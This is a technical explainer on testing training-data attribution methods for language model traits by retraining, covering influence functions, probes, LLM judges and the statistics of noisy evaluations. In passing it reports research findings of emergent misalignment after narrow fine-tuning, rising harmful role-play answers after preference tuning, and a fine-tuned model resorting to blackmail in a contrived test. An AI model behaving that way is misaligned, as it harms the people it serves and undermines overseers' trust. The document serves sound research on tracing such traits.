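# Testing influence estimates for language model traits by retraining

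## What an influence score predicts about a trait

Training data attribution (attribution, for short) estimates how much each example in a model's training set contributed to something the model does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines this contribution as how the output would change if someone removed the example or changed its weight in training. Each example gets an influence score, and a positive score means that the example should strengthen the behaviour.

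In early work on neural networks, researchers asked about single predictions, such as why a classifier mislabelled one image. With language models, they now also ask about traits, which are dispositions that show across many prompts, such as a tendency to refuse, to flatter or to express harmful views. Influence scores for a trait predict how the trait would differ if the model had been trained on different data. Researchers can check this prediction by counterfactual retraining, which means training again from the same starting model on altered data.

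### Training stages and adapters

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower a loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the training text. Developers train models in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models, describes them in order: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

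Pre-training uses a very large, mixed body of text. Mid-training follows with a smaller, more selective mixture. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation of the same family, describes this mixture as specialised data introduced during the final phase of pre-training. SFT trains the model on example prompts and responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely than the worse, and reinforcement learning rewards answers the model itself produces. Attribution usually covers only one of these stages, so scores over SFT examples carry no information about habits the model acquired in mid-training.

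Repeating a training stage for every altered data set takes a lot of compute, so many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, they train two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, and the network computes with $W + BA$. The rank $r$ limits the number of trained parameters. At rank 64, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, put rank-64 adapters on all the layers of a mid-trained Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and trained them on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published SFT set.

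### Traits and emergent misalignment

Rosser and Lee studied a range of traits: bold type and other formatting, arguing both sides of a question, appealing to ethical frameworks, leaning liberal in politics, giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing a request while redirecting the user. For each trait, they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and had a language model (an "LLM judge") score the answers against the rubric. The trait score is the average rating or the share of answers that show the trait.

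Emergent misalignment has an unusually clear origin in data. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the effect broad yet uneven because it varies from one evaluation question to the next. It can also be large. In one run in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate from 0.0 to 40.7 and lowered the mean alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2.

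Attribution researchers like to test cases where they already know which training examples are responsible for a trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of bad and harmless examples in four data sets, so they could check whether a method ranked the bad ones highest. Training examples have no such labels for a trait like the tendency to argue both sides.

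### Deriving the influence function

The influence function is the attribution method with the most explicit prediction. It goes back to robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. The derivation needs some notation:

- $N$ is the number of training examples, and $z_i$ is the $i$-th of them (in SFT, a prompt with its response).
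- $\theta$ is the vector of all the parameters that training may change.
- $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta)$ is the average loss over the training set.
- $\theta^\star$ is the parameter vector at which $J$ is lowest, that is, the trained model.
- $f(\theta)$ is the target function, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the trait.

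Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the optimum move:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters) is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The term with the second derivatives of $L$ carries a factor $\epsilon$ and drops out, which leaves

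$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}+\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Here $H=\nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves when the parameters move in a given direction. Its inverse enlarges moves in flat directions, which the rest of the data hardly constrain, and shrinks moves in steep ones; Koh and Liang speak of the "resistance" of the other training points. The last step is the chain rule:

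$$I_f(z)=\frac{d f(\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

A positive $I_f(z)$ predicts that more weight on $z$ raises $f$ and that less weight lowers it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) uses this convention, with $f$ as the average log-likelihood per token of a set of answers that show the trait. The meaning of the sign varies between papers. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks a harmful training example. Some papers define influence as the effect of removing $z$, which reverses the sign.

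For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced it with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and breaks the layer's curvature into two much smaller matrices. They did the harder calculation, solving for $H^{-1}\nabla f$, only once per target, then took the dot product of the result with the gradient of each of the $N$ training examples.

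The derivation also assumes that the optimum is unique and that training has reached it. Grosse and colleagues point out that neither assumption holds for large networks. They interpret the formula as approximating a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the model changes when one training example's weight is adjusted and the model is kept close to its current parameters and outputs.

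### What removing a set predicts

In the average loss every example has weight $1/N$, so deleting $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/N$. To first order the effects of several deletions add up. For a set $S$ of removed examples, the influence function predicts

$$f(\theta_{-S})-f(\theta^\star)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\in S}I_f(z),$$

where $\theta_{-S}$ is the model retrained without $S$.

If $N=25{,}000$ and we remove 2,500 examples with a mean score of 2, their scores sum to 5,000, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-5{,}000/25{,}000=-0.2$. When $f$ is a mean log-likelihood, this is a fall of 0.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). Deleting a single example with a score of 2 should lower $f$ by only 0.00008.

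The formula also predicts the effect of removing examples at random. At an exact optimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, and so do their influence scores. Deleting 2,500 random examples should then leave $f$ unchanged on average. Fine-tuning stops short of the optimum, so the scores only roughly cancel, and a retrained model can change merely because it saw less data. Experimenters therefore also retrain a model after deleting an equal number of random examples, for comparison.

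### From nats per token to the frequency of a trait

The target function measures the probability the model assigns to certain fixed texts, while the trait score is based on texts the model writes itself. We therefore can't tell from a fall of 0.2 nats per token in the target function how much less often the trait will appear. Luo and colleagues measure the two separately in their study of abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer. Their target function $f$, which they call a proxy, uses 300 held-out questions with abstaining responses. They measure the behaviour itself as the share of unanswerable questions on which the retrained model abstains.

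The two numbers can diverge for several reasons. One is that the same fall in log probability lowers a likely token's probability by more than an unlikely token's. A fall of 0.2 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 0.82. Suppose the first token of an answer decides whether the model refuses. If the refusing token had a probability of 0.95, it falls to 0.78, and refusals become visibly rarer. If it started at 0.01, it falls to 0.008, a change that no evaluation of ordinary size would detect.

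Most tokens in an answer, however, don't determine whether it shows the trait. A long refusal consists largely of explanation and politeness, and $f$ averages over all of it. A fall in $f$ may therefore reflect only a change in wording, with the model refusing as often as before. Over 100 tokens, a drop of 0.2 in log-probability per token makes that exact answer about 500 million times less likely, but the model can still express the trait in other words. $f$ also doesn't compare answers that show the trait with answers that don't. If removal makes both less likely by the same factor, their relative likelihood stays the same. Only measurements on retrained models can establish how closely changes in $f$ track changes in the trait score.

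### Other ways of scoring examples

Influence functions belong to the gradient-based family, which estimates the effect of a data change from derivatives at the trained model. The simplest member leaves out $H$ and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A second family retrains many models on different subsets of the data and fits a rule that links the subset to the output. This comes closest to the counterfactual, but Kowal and colleagues note that the older versions, which delete single examples or average over many combinations, take too much compute even for small models. Three kinds of scorer that take less compute matter for traits, and none of them needs a Hessian.

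Activation similarity compares a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers produce when it reads text. Rosser and Lee ran the mid-trained model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, chosen to bring out the trait, and averaged the difference in activations between the two models to get a direction for the trait. They then computed the same difference for every training document and scored each document by how closely its difference lined up with that direction. A high score means that fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the document in much the same way as on the trait prompts, but the document need not have caused either change.

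To build a linear probe for each trait, Rosser and Lee had a larger Olmo model write responses at the two extremes of the rubric, then fitted a logistic regression that separates the two groups by their activations. The regression weights define a direction $\hat w$ of length one, and the score of a document $x$ is $\hat w^\top(h(x)-\mu)$, where $h(x)$ is the document's mean activation and $\mu$ is the mean over the training set. Kowal and colleagues relate such scores to influence functions. They use the activation along the probe direction as the target and replace both the Hessian and the term that links the activations of the two texts through the parameters with identity matrices. The result is close to a plain dot product between direction and activation. On 1,000 examples, this took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the influence function. Because these approximations are drastic,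 the derivation shows that the two methods are related but gives little assurance that the dot product is accurate. Kowal and colleagues point out one weakness, which is that the dot product is high for text the model would have produced anyway, and training on such text changes little. Luo and colleagues found a related difference in their abstention data, where the examples at both ends of the influence ranking lay further along the probe direction than the average example but were not the most extreme.

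Rosser and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, giving it each training document with the trait's rubric and asking for a rating from −5 to 5. They told it to disregard the topic, look for response patterns that might reinforce the trait indirectly, and give most ordinary answers a 0. The judge has no access to the parameters of the model under study, so its rating is an informed guess about what the model would learn from a document. The many zeros also make the ranking coarse. If fewer than 2,500 documents get a positive rating, the rest of a 2,500-document removal has to come from documents tied at 0.

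### Order, direction and size

Influence scores can predict three things about how removing training data changes a trait's measured value $f$: the order of the effects (removing set A lowers $f$ more than removing set B), their direction (removing A lowers $f$) and their size (removing A lowers $f$ by 0.2). Suppose the scores predict changes of −0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. If retraining gives −0.6 and −0.3, the order and direction are right, but the changes are three times as large as predicted. If it gives −0.1 and −0.2, the direction is right but the order is wrong. If it gives +0.05 and +0.10, the order is right but the direction is wrong, which can happen when something common to all the retrained models, such as a shorter training run, raises $f$.

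The best evidence that one of these claims can hold while another fails comes from much simpler models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five data sets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups of training points, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, retrained without each group and compared the actual effect with the group's summed influence. The summed influences ranked the groups very accurately, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, and usually had the right sign, but their size was often far off and usually too small.

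Curvature explains much of the shortfall. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing a large group also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. For example, deleting one of fifty near-duplicates changes almost nothing because the model can still learn the same thing from the other forty-nine, while deleting all fifty may change a lot. Koh and colleagues proved that influence underestimates the effect in restricted cases such as exact copies, but they also constructed counterexamples where it does not. Logistic regression also has a single optimum, unlike a language model. Their correlations therefore give reason to hope that influence scores will rank effects well in language models, but don't show that they will.

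Attribution tests check different parts of a prediction. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over many random subsets of the training data, tests order but not size. Top-k removal, which deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains, mainly tests direction, and only for examples at the top of the ranking. What retraining can check also depends on the scoring method. An influence function predicts an amount in the units of $f$, so retraining can show that the prediction is off by a factor of three. A judge's rating of 4 or a probe score of 1.7 has no such units, so retraining can check only the order and direction it implies.

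## Choosing the trait measure and the number of runs

Retraining can test an influence score only if the experimenter can measure the trait precisely enough to detect a change. This precision depends on the prompts, the rubric, the judge, and the number of answers and training runs.

### Prompts and rubrics

The evaluation prompts should not appear in the training data or the target function. If the same questions are used for both attribution and evaluation, removing training data could change the answers to those questions without changing the trait elsewhere. Luo and colleagues kept the 300 questions behind their target function separate from both the SFT data and the evaluation. They evaluated on 100 prompts from each of the 18 available data sets in AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should often decline. An LLM judge decided whether the model abstained in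 each answer, regardless of the answer's length or accuracy.

A model that declined every question would get a perfect trait score, so the paper also reports precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Other traits need a similar check. A test of flattery, for instance, should include work that deserves praise.

The rubric determines what the trait score measures. For the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid, Rosser and Lee gave +5 to answers that prominently use the word "valid" or a close equivalent, +3 to validating language without those words, and −5 to answers that deal only with the facts. A model that expressed the same sympathy without those words would score lower on this scale. The mean rating can also fall because strong cases become milder, even if just as many answers show the trait. Reporting the share of answers above a fixed threshold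 alongside the mean distinguishes this from a drop in how many answers show the trait.

Trait scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. A reader who tried a quick replication of Rosser and Lee's post commented that 69% of the base model's answers contained bold type, compared with 29% in the post, and suggested that different questions might explain the gap. Scores from different prompt sets are hard to compare, so every retrained model in a test should answer the same prompts.

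### Checking the judge

An LLM judge's trait scores may reflect something other than the trait. The mid-trained model in Rosser and Lee's experiments often wandered off the task, and their first judge lowered its trait scores for this. They rewrote the judge's prompt and added a second rating for whether the text was a usable answer from an assistant. The mid-trained model scored above zero on this scale 14.5% of the time, their own fine-tuned model 49%, and the published Olmo 3 model 98%. Models with lower trait scores often had lower assistant scores too. A removal that only makes a model worse at answering can therefore look as if it removed the trait, unless the experimenter reports both ratings.

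To find out how often the judge errs, people can label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Let $q$ be the true share of answers that show the trait, $s$ the share of those that the judge recognises, and $c$ the share of the remaining answers that it correctly passes over. The judge then reports

$$q_{\text{obs}}=s\,q+(1-c)(1-q),$$

and a true difference between two models shrinks by the factor $s+c-1$. With $s=c=0.9$, a difference of 10 points appears as 8. For a rare trait, false alarms can make up most of the score: at a true rate of 1%, with $s=0.9$ and $c=0.95$, the judge reports nearly 6%.

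Shrinkage makes a real effect harder to detect, but errors that differ between models can create a false one. Suppose two models each show the trait in half their answers, but $c$ is 0.90 for one and 0.85 for the other because their styles differ. The judge's scores for the two models will then differ by 2.5 points, and collecting more answers won't remove that gap. The labelled sample should therefore include answers both from models retrained after targeted removal and from models retrained after random removal.

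Raw agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy when the trait is rare. If 5% of answers show the trait, a judge that always outputs "no" agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it is zero for this judge.

Labels from a stronger model cost less than human ones. Rosser and Lee used Claude Opus 4.6's ratings of a sample of 100 documents as the reference when choosing the model and prompt for their training-document judge. This comparison can reveal where the cheaper judge makes avoidable errors, but both models may misapply the rubric in the same way, so at least a small set of human labels is still worth collecting.

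### Comparing the target function with the trait score

To test how good a proxy the target function $f$ is for the trait score, the experimenter can compute both for a set of models and check whether they are correlated.

Checkpoints saved during a single training run provide such a set with the least compute. They can be misleading, however, because almost everything changes as training proceeds. A model that is learning to answer as an assistant may assign more probability to refusals and also refuse more often, so the two measures will rise together even if changes to the data affect them quite differently. Models retrained on different subsets of the data for the same number of steps give a better test, because they differ in the way that removing data makes models differ. An experimenter who trains such models for a linear datamodeling score can use them here without further training.

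Noise in the trait score limits how strongly a stand-in for the trait can correlate with it. Suppose the true trait rates of the retrained models have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean near 50%. With 100 answers per model, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, so only $9/(9+25)=26\%$ of the observed variance comes from true differences between models. Even a perfect stand-in for the trait would then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.26}=0.51$ with the measured score. With 1,570 answers per model, the limit rises to 0.92. Noise limits the linear datamodeling score in a similar way.

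The slope of the relationship matters as well as the correlation. If the trait score falls by 4 points for every 0.1 nats per token that $f$ falls, and the influence scores predict that $f$ will fall by 0.02 nats per token, the trait score should fall by only 0.8 points, too little for any practical evaluation to detect. The experimenter can calculate this before retraining, and then remove more examples or choose another target function.

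When $f$ and the trait score don't move together, retraining on the top-ranked examples tests both the attribution method and the use of $f$ as a stand-in for the trait. A removal might lower $f$ by exactly the predicted amount and leave the trait unchanged. Judged by the trait score alone, the influence scores would seem to have failed, even though they predicted the change in $f$ correctly. Measuring $f$ on the retrained models distinguishes a failure of the attribution method from a poor stand-in, and it takes only a forward pass over a few hundred fixed answers.

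The design of the target answers can reduce the mismatch. Luo and colleagues had another language model write one short sentence of abstention for each question, with no explanation and no mention of the topic, so nearly all the tokens in $f$ relate to abstaining. However, $f$ then covers only brief, generic abstentions, while their judge also counts long ones. One can also subtract the log-likelihood of an answer without the trait from that of an answer with it, so that a change that makes both less likely cancels out.

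### Noise between training runs

Two models trained on the same data usually get different trait scores. Some of the difference comes from random sampling of answers and inconsistent judging, and scoring more answers averages this out. The rest comes from differences in the initial parameter values and in the order of the data, which affects which examples share a batch and which come last. Only more training runs average out this part. Fine-tuning starts from fixed weights, so initialisation matters less than when training from scratch, though a new low-rank adapter usually starts with one random matrix.

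For single examples, this training noise can be large enough to hide the influence that attribution tries to estimate. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated the effect of removing an example as a random variable. They trained small image classifiers with and without each example, on 150 handwritten digits or 500 small photographs. They did ten runs per condition and kept the last five checkpoints of each, which gave them 50 models per condition. For every pair of a training and a test image, they then tested whether the removal's effect on the test loss could be distinguished from the noise.

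When the initial parameters varied between runs, the effect of a training example usually couldn't be distinguished from noise. The average p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large if the example had no influence) was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When all runs started from the same parameters and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that initialisation was the larger source of noise.

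Their experiment on a vision transformer with low-rank adapters is closer to language model fine-tuning. With the initialisation fixed, the average p-value for the digits was 0.786, compared with 0.370 for a three-layer convolutional network with about as many trainable parameters. Changes in batch order alone were therefore enough to hide the effect of one example in the transformer. Estimates from influence functions and gradient products didn't track the average effects of retraining. They corresponded more closely to the effect of a single extra training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues advise relying on attribution only for the rare pairs whose effect is stable across runs.

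These experiments are old and small, and they concern single examples. A trait test removes hundreds or thousands of examples, whose effects add up if they are in the same direction, while the noise of a training run stays roughly constant. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate the noise in a trait test, but they are a good reason to measure it.

#### What a fixed data order gains and hides

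One way to reduce the noise is to use the same data order in every run. Luo and colleagues shuffled their SFT data once with a fixed seed and used the first 64,000 examples for all interventions, so that reshuffling could not explain differences between their models.

The way an experimenter removes examples affects how much of the training order is preserved. With 64,000 examples and batches of 128, one pass takes 500 steps. If the experimenter deletes 1,600 examples from the file, the first batch loses about three, and later examples move up to fill the gaps. By the end of training, the remaining examples appear about 12 steps early, in batches with different examples. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by leaving each removed example in its place and giving its loss a weight of zero.

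In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) see a problem with relying on a single seed, even when the batches match perfectly. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change to the data may send the run to a different region of parameter space. Fixing the seed then only hides how much the outcome varies. The same change might lower the trait score by five points under one data order and raise it by two under another.

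They tested this by removing 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to improve a vision transformer. In one condition, they chose images separately for each of ten seeds, using influence scores from the model trained with that seed. In the other, they chose the images with the best average predicted effect over all ten seeds. Both methods raised test accuracy, but the averaged choice raised it more on average. If the influence scores had captured effects specific to each seed, the seed-specific choice should have done better.

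A practical compromise is to use each of several seeds for both the targeted and the random removal. Comparing models with the same seed keeps any benefit of the shared order, and comparing the effect across seeds shows how much it varies.

#### Attribution to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and change what attribution is supposed to predict. Training on a data set $D$ yields a probability distribution over models, and therefore over any measurement $m$, such as the trait score. Write $P_D$ for the distribution of $m$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is then

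$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is some way of comparing two distributions. It can be the difference in means, which is the quantity most trait tests estimate. It can also be the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Which example counts as most influential can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average result or in the spread across runs. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread much further apart. The same could happen with a trait. Suppose every model trained on the full data refuses half of some set of requests, but after a removal, half the retrained models refuse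 20% and the other half refuse 80%. The mean is unchanged, even though the removal clearly affected the models. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) proposes a related measure, which scores a set of examples by how much its removal increases uncertainty about a query.

The distributional view also explains some failures to predict the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual results for individual models, but a clear correlation once they averaged over seeds. Nguyen and colleagues' results for averages were less encouraging, but the two groups used different estimators. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the clear correlation using unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and takes more compute than an influence function.

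For trait tests on language models, it is still more realistic to test for a change in the mean than in the variance, because detecting a doubling of the variance between runs would take roughly 65 retrained models per condition. This estimate assumes normally distributed scores and 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the variance does double).

### How many answers and how many runs

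Answer sampling sets a minimum for the size of an evaluation. For a yes/no trait with a rate $p$, and $n$ independent answers from each of two models, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p=0.5$ and $n=100$, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, to be significant at the 5% level. A true effect of 14 points would be significant only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 20 points.

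Turning the formula round gives the number of answers needed to detect a difference $d$ with 80% power:

$$n\approx\frac{2.8^2\times 2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a 5-point effect on a trait that appears in about 50% of answers takes about 1,570 answers per model. With the judge that is right 90% of the time, the measured effect shrinks to 4 points and the number of answers needed rises to about 2,450. Rare traits vary less from answer to answer, so distinguishing a rate of 10% from 5% takes only about 430 answers per model.

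These numbers require answers to be independent, but repeated answers to one prompt aren't. If a model always refuses a certain request, its hundredth answer adds nothing to the first. If each prompt gets $k$ answers, and differences between prompts account for a share $\rho$ of the variance, the effective number of independent answers is the total divided by $1+(k-1)\rho$. In a positive control on emergent misalignment, Rosser and Lee sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions. If $\rho$ were 0.2, those 800 answers would estimate the general rate of misalignment about as precisely as 38 answers to 38 different questions.

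The loss is smaller when two models answer the same prompts, because a prompt that always draws a refusal adds the same amount to both scores. The remaining variation is in the effect itself, since a removal may change the answers to some prompts and not to others. Repeated answers therefore help measure what happened on those eight questions, but writing more prompts is a better way to learn about the trait. This matters especially for emergent misalignment, which varies widely from question to question.

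Noise between runs comes on top. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true trait rate between training runs on the same data. With $R$ runs per condition and $n$ answers per run,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 3 points. With one run per condition and 1,570 answers from each, the standard error is 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 from sampling alone, so a 5-point effect is again too small to detect reliably. The table shows how many runs are needed to detect it with 80% power when $p$ is near 50%.

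| Answers per run | Runs per condition | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 1,570 | 7 | 10,990 |
| Unlimited | 6 | – |

With so few runs, a t-test needs one or two more than the table shows. Retraining accounted for most of the time and cost of Rosser and Lee's experiments, so in a setting like theirs it makes sense to sample many answers from each model, although past a certain point more answers can't replace more runs.

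To estimate $\sigma$, the experimenter can retrain on the unchanged data with several seeds and subtract the sampling variance $p(1-p)/n$ from the variance of the scores. The estimate will be rough, since with five runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

The random-removal baseline also varies with which examples are deleted, so it needs several random sets. Luo and colleagues drew several and plotted their mean with a 95% interval. That interval describes the uncertainty of the mean, so a single targeted run can easily fall outside it by chance. If four random removals have a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for their mean is about ±5 points, but a fifth random removal could land anywhere within about ±11. A targeted run 7 points below the random mean is therefore within the range expected by chance.

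### Testing many traits and methods at once

Broad studies make many comparisons. The Olmo 3 filtering study, for example, has seven traits, four attribution methods and two removal levels, which give $7\times4\times2=56$ tests. If no removal had any effect, about three tests ($56\times0.05=2.8$) would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{56}$, or 94%. In two-sided tests, about half of the false positives would show the trait becoming stronger and the rest would show it becoming weaker, so chance alone would produce a chart with one or two striking reductions.

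The tests are rarely independent, because targeted removals share baselines. If a single random-removal model is the baseline for all seven traits and four methods at one removal level, 28 tests depend on it. If that model happens to score high on refusal, all four methods will seem to reduce refusal.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 56 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0009, which requires a difference of more than 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. With 100 answers per model, this raises the threshold from 14 to about 23 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power takes about 3,500 answers per model, even without noise between runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below $0.05\,i/56$, where $i$ is its position in the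 list, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5% or less.

Naming one trait, one method and one removal level in advance as the main test takes less compute. The experimenter can treat the other results as leads and repeat the promising ones with new seeds and a new random baseline. Of 2.8 false positives, only about 0.14 should pass a second test at the 5% level, on average. Repetition also catches training runs that went wrong. In the Olmo 3 study, one probe-based removal seemed to work for the habit of citing ethical frameworks, but the retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on every other trait too, which suggests that fine-tuning had largely failed.

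## Choosing which training run to repeat

Testing an influence score exactly would mean repeating a model's whole training without the examples in question, which hardly anyone can afford for a large model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes over 160 billion tokens. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, about 2,500 times fewer. Experimenters therefore repeat a smaller run instead, but each way of shrinking the run rules out some conclusions about the original model.

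### Repeating one stage from a fixed checkpoint

The most common choice is to start from the checkpoint saved before one training stage and repeat only that stage. Luo and colleagues did this with SFT. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, did it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning. Its researchers ranked OLMo 2's preference data, either deleted the top 30,000 pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

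Repeating one training stage can test only what that stage's data contributed, so the experimenter should measure the trait before and after each stage and repeat the stage in which it changed. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's experiment, the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to a set of role-play prompts 39.3% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint did so 70.0% of the time. Repeating DPO on altered data can test explanations for this rise of about 31 points. The initial 39.3% came from earlier stages, even if some change to the DPO data would bring the final rate below that level.

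The starting model can affect a trait even when the trait first becomes visible during fine-tuning. Researchers at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo SFT data, using answers written by different models. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers to the same prompts, so the answers were the main cause. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers. This trait was weaker than after Gemini's own SFT, which suggests that the prompts affect it. But an Olmo base model trained on the same Olmo data showed much less of it than the Gemini base did. Repeating only the Gemini fine-tuning would not have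 revealed the base model's contribution.

### LoRA on a small sample

A single fine-tuning stage may still be too long to repeat dozens of times. Rosser and Lee shortened it by training a LoRA adapter on a stratified sample, which keeps the categories in the same proportions as the full data. Attribution also takes less compute with LoRA, because it needs gradients only for the adapter's parameters.

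Quirke and colleagues show that influence scores can predict the results of a LoRA run well. They trained rank-32 adapters on text related to biosecurity and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test, using a method that differentiates through the whole training run. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped 10% of tokens at random. But both the attribution and the retraining used LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show that the same tokens would matter most if training changed all the weights. The experiment also measured loss on a narrow field of knowledge, which is easier to predict than a trait.

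Sampling can also drop rare sources. Suppose 500 of 2.5 million SFT examples teach a model an unusual habit. A 1% sample contains five of them on average, and about one sample in 25 contains at most one. Stratifying by category doesn't help if the examples are spread thinly over large categories.

A sample also has less redundancy than the full data. If the full data contain fifty near-duplicates of an example, a 1% sample will usually have at most one, so deleting it leaves the model no other copies to learn from. Each example in the sample also has 100 times as much weight in the average loss as it would in the full data. A removal that works on the sample is therefore weak evidence that removing the same share would work on the full data. The most important comparison is worth repeating once on a larger sample, to see whether the effect shrinks.

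### Smaller models of the same family

If the training data affect small and large models in the same way, an experimenter can retrain the small one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this on language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten data sets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from data selection methods. They checked whether the data sets that gave the small models a low loss on a test also gave the largest model a low loss.

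The losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter model, although its training took 175 times less compute. This held even on tests such as HellaSwag, where small models chose the right answer no more often than chance, because the loss reflects changes in probability that are too small to alter the answer. The 40-million-parameter model, trained with 370 times less compute, tracked the large model on four of the six test sets but did worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

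Changing the whole source of the training data is a much larger intervention than removing some examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well influence scores for single examples transfer between models, but only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from the largest model had an LDS of 0.21 when used to predict that model's own outputs, and scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. The smaller models' scores were almost as accurate, but even the largest model's scores were weak predictors.

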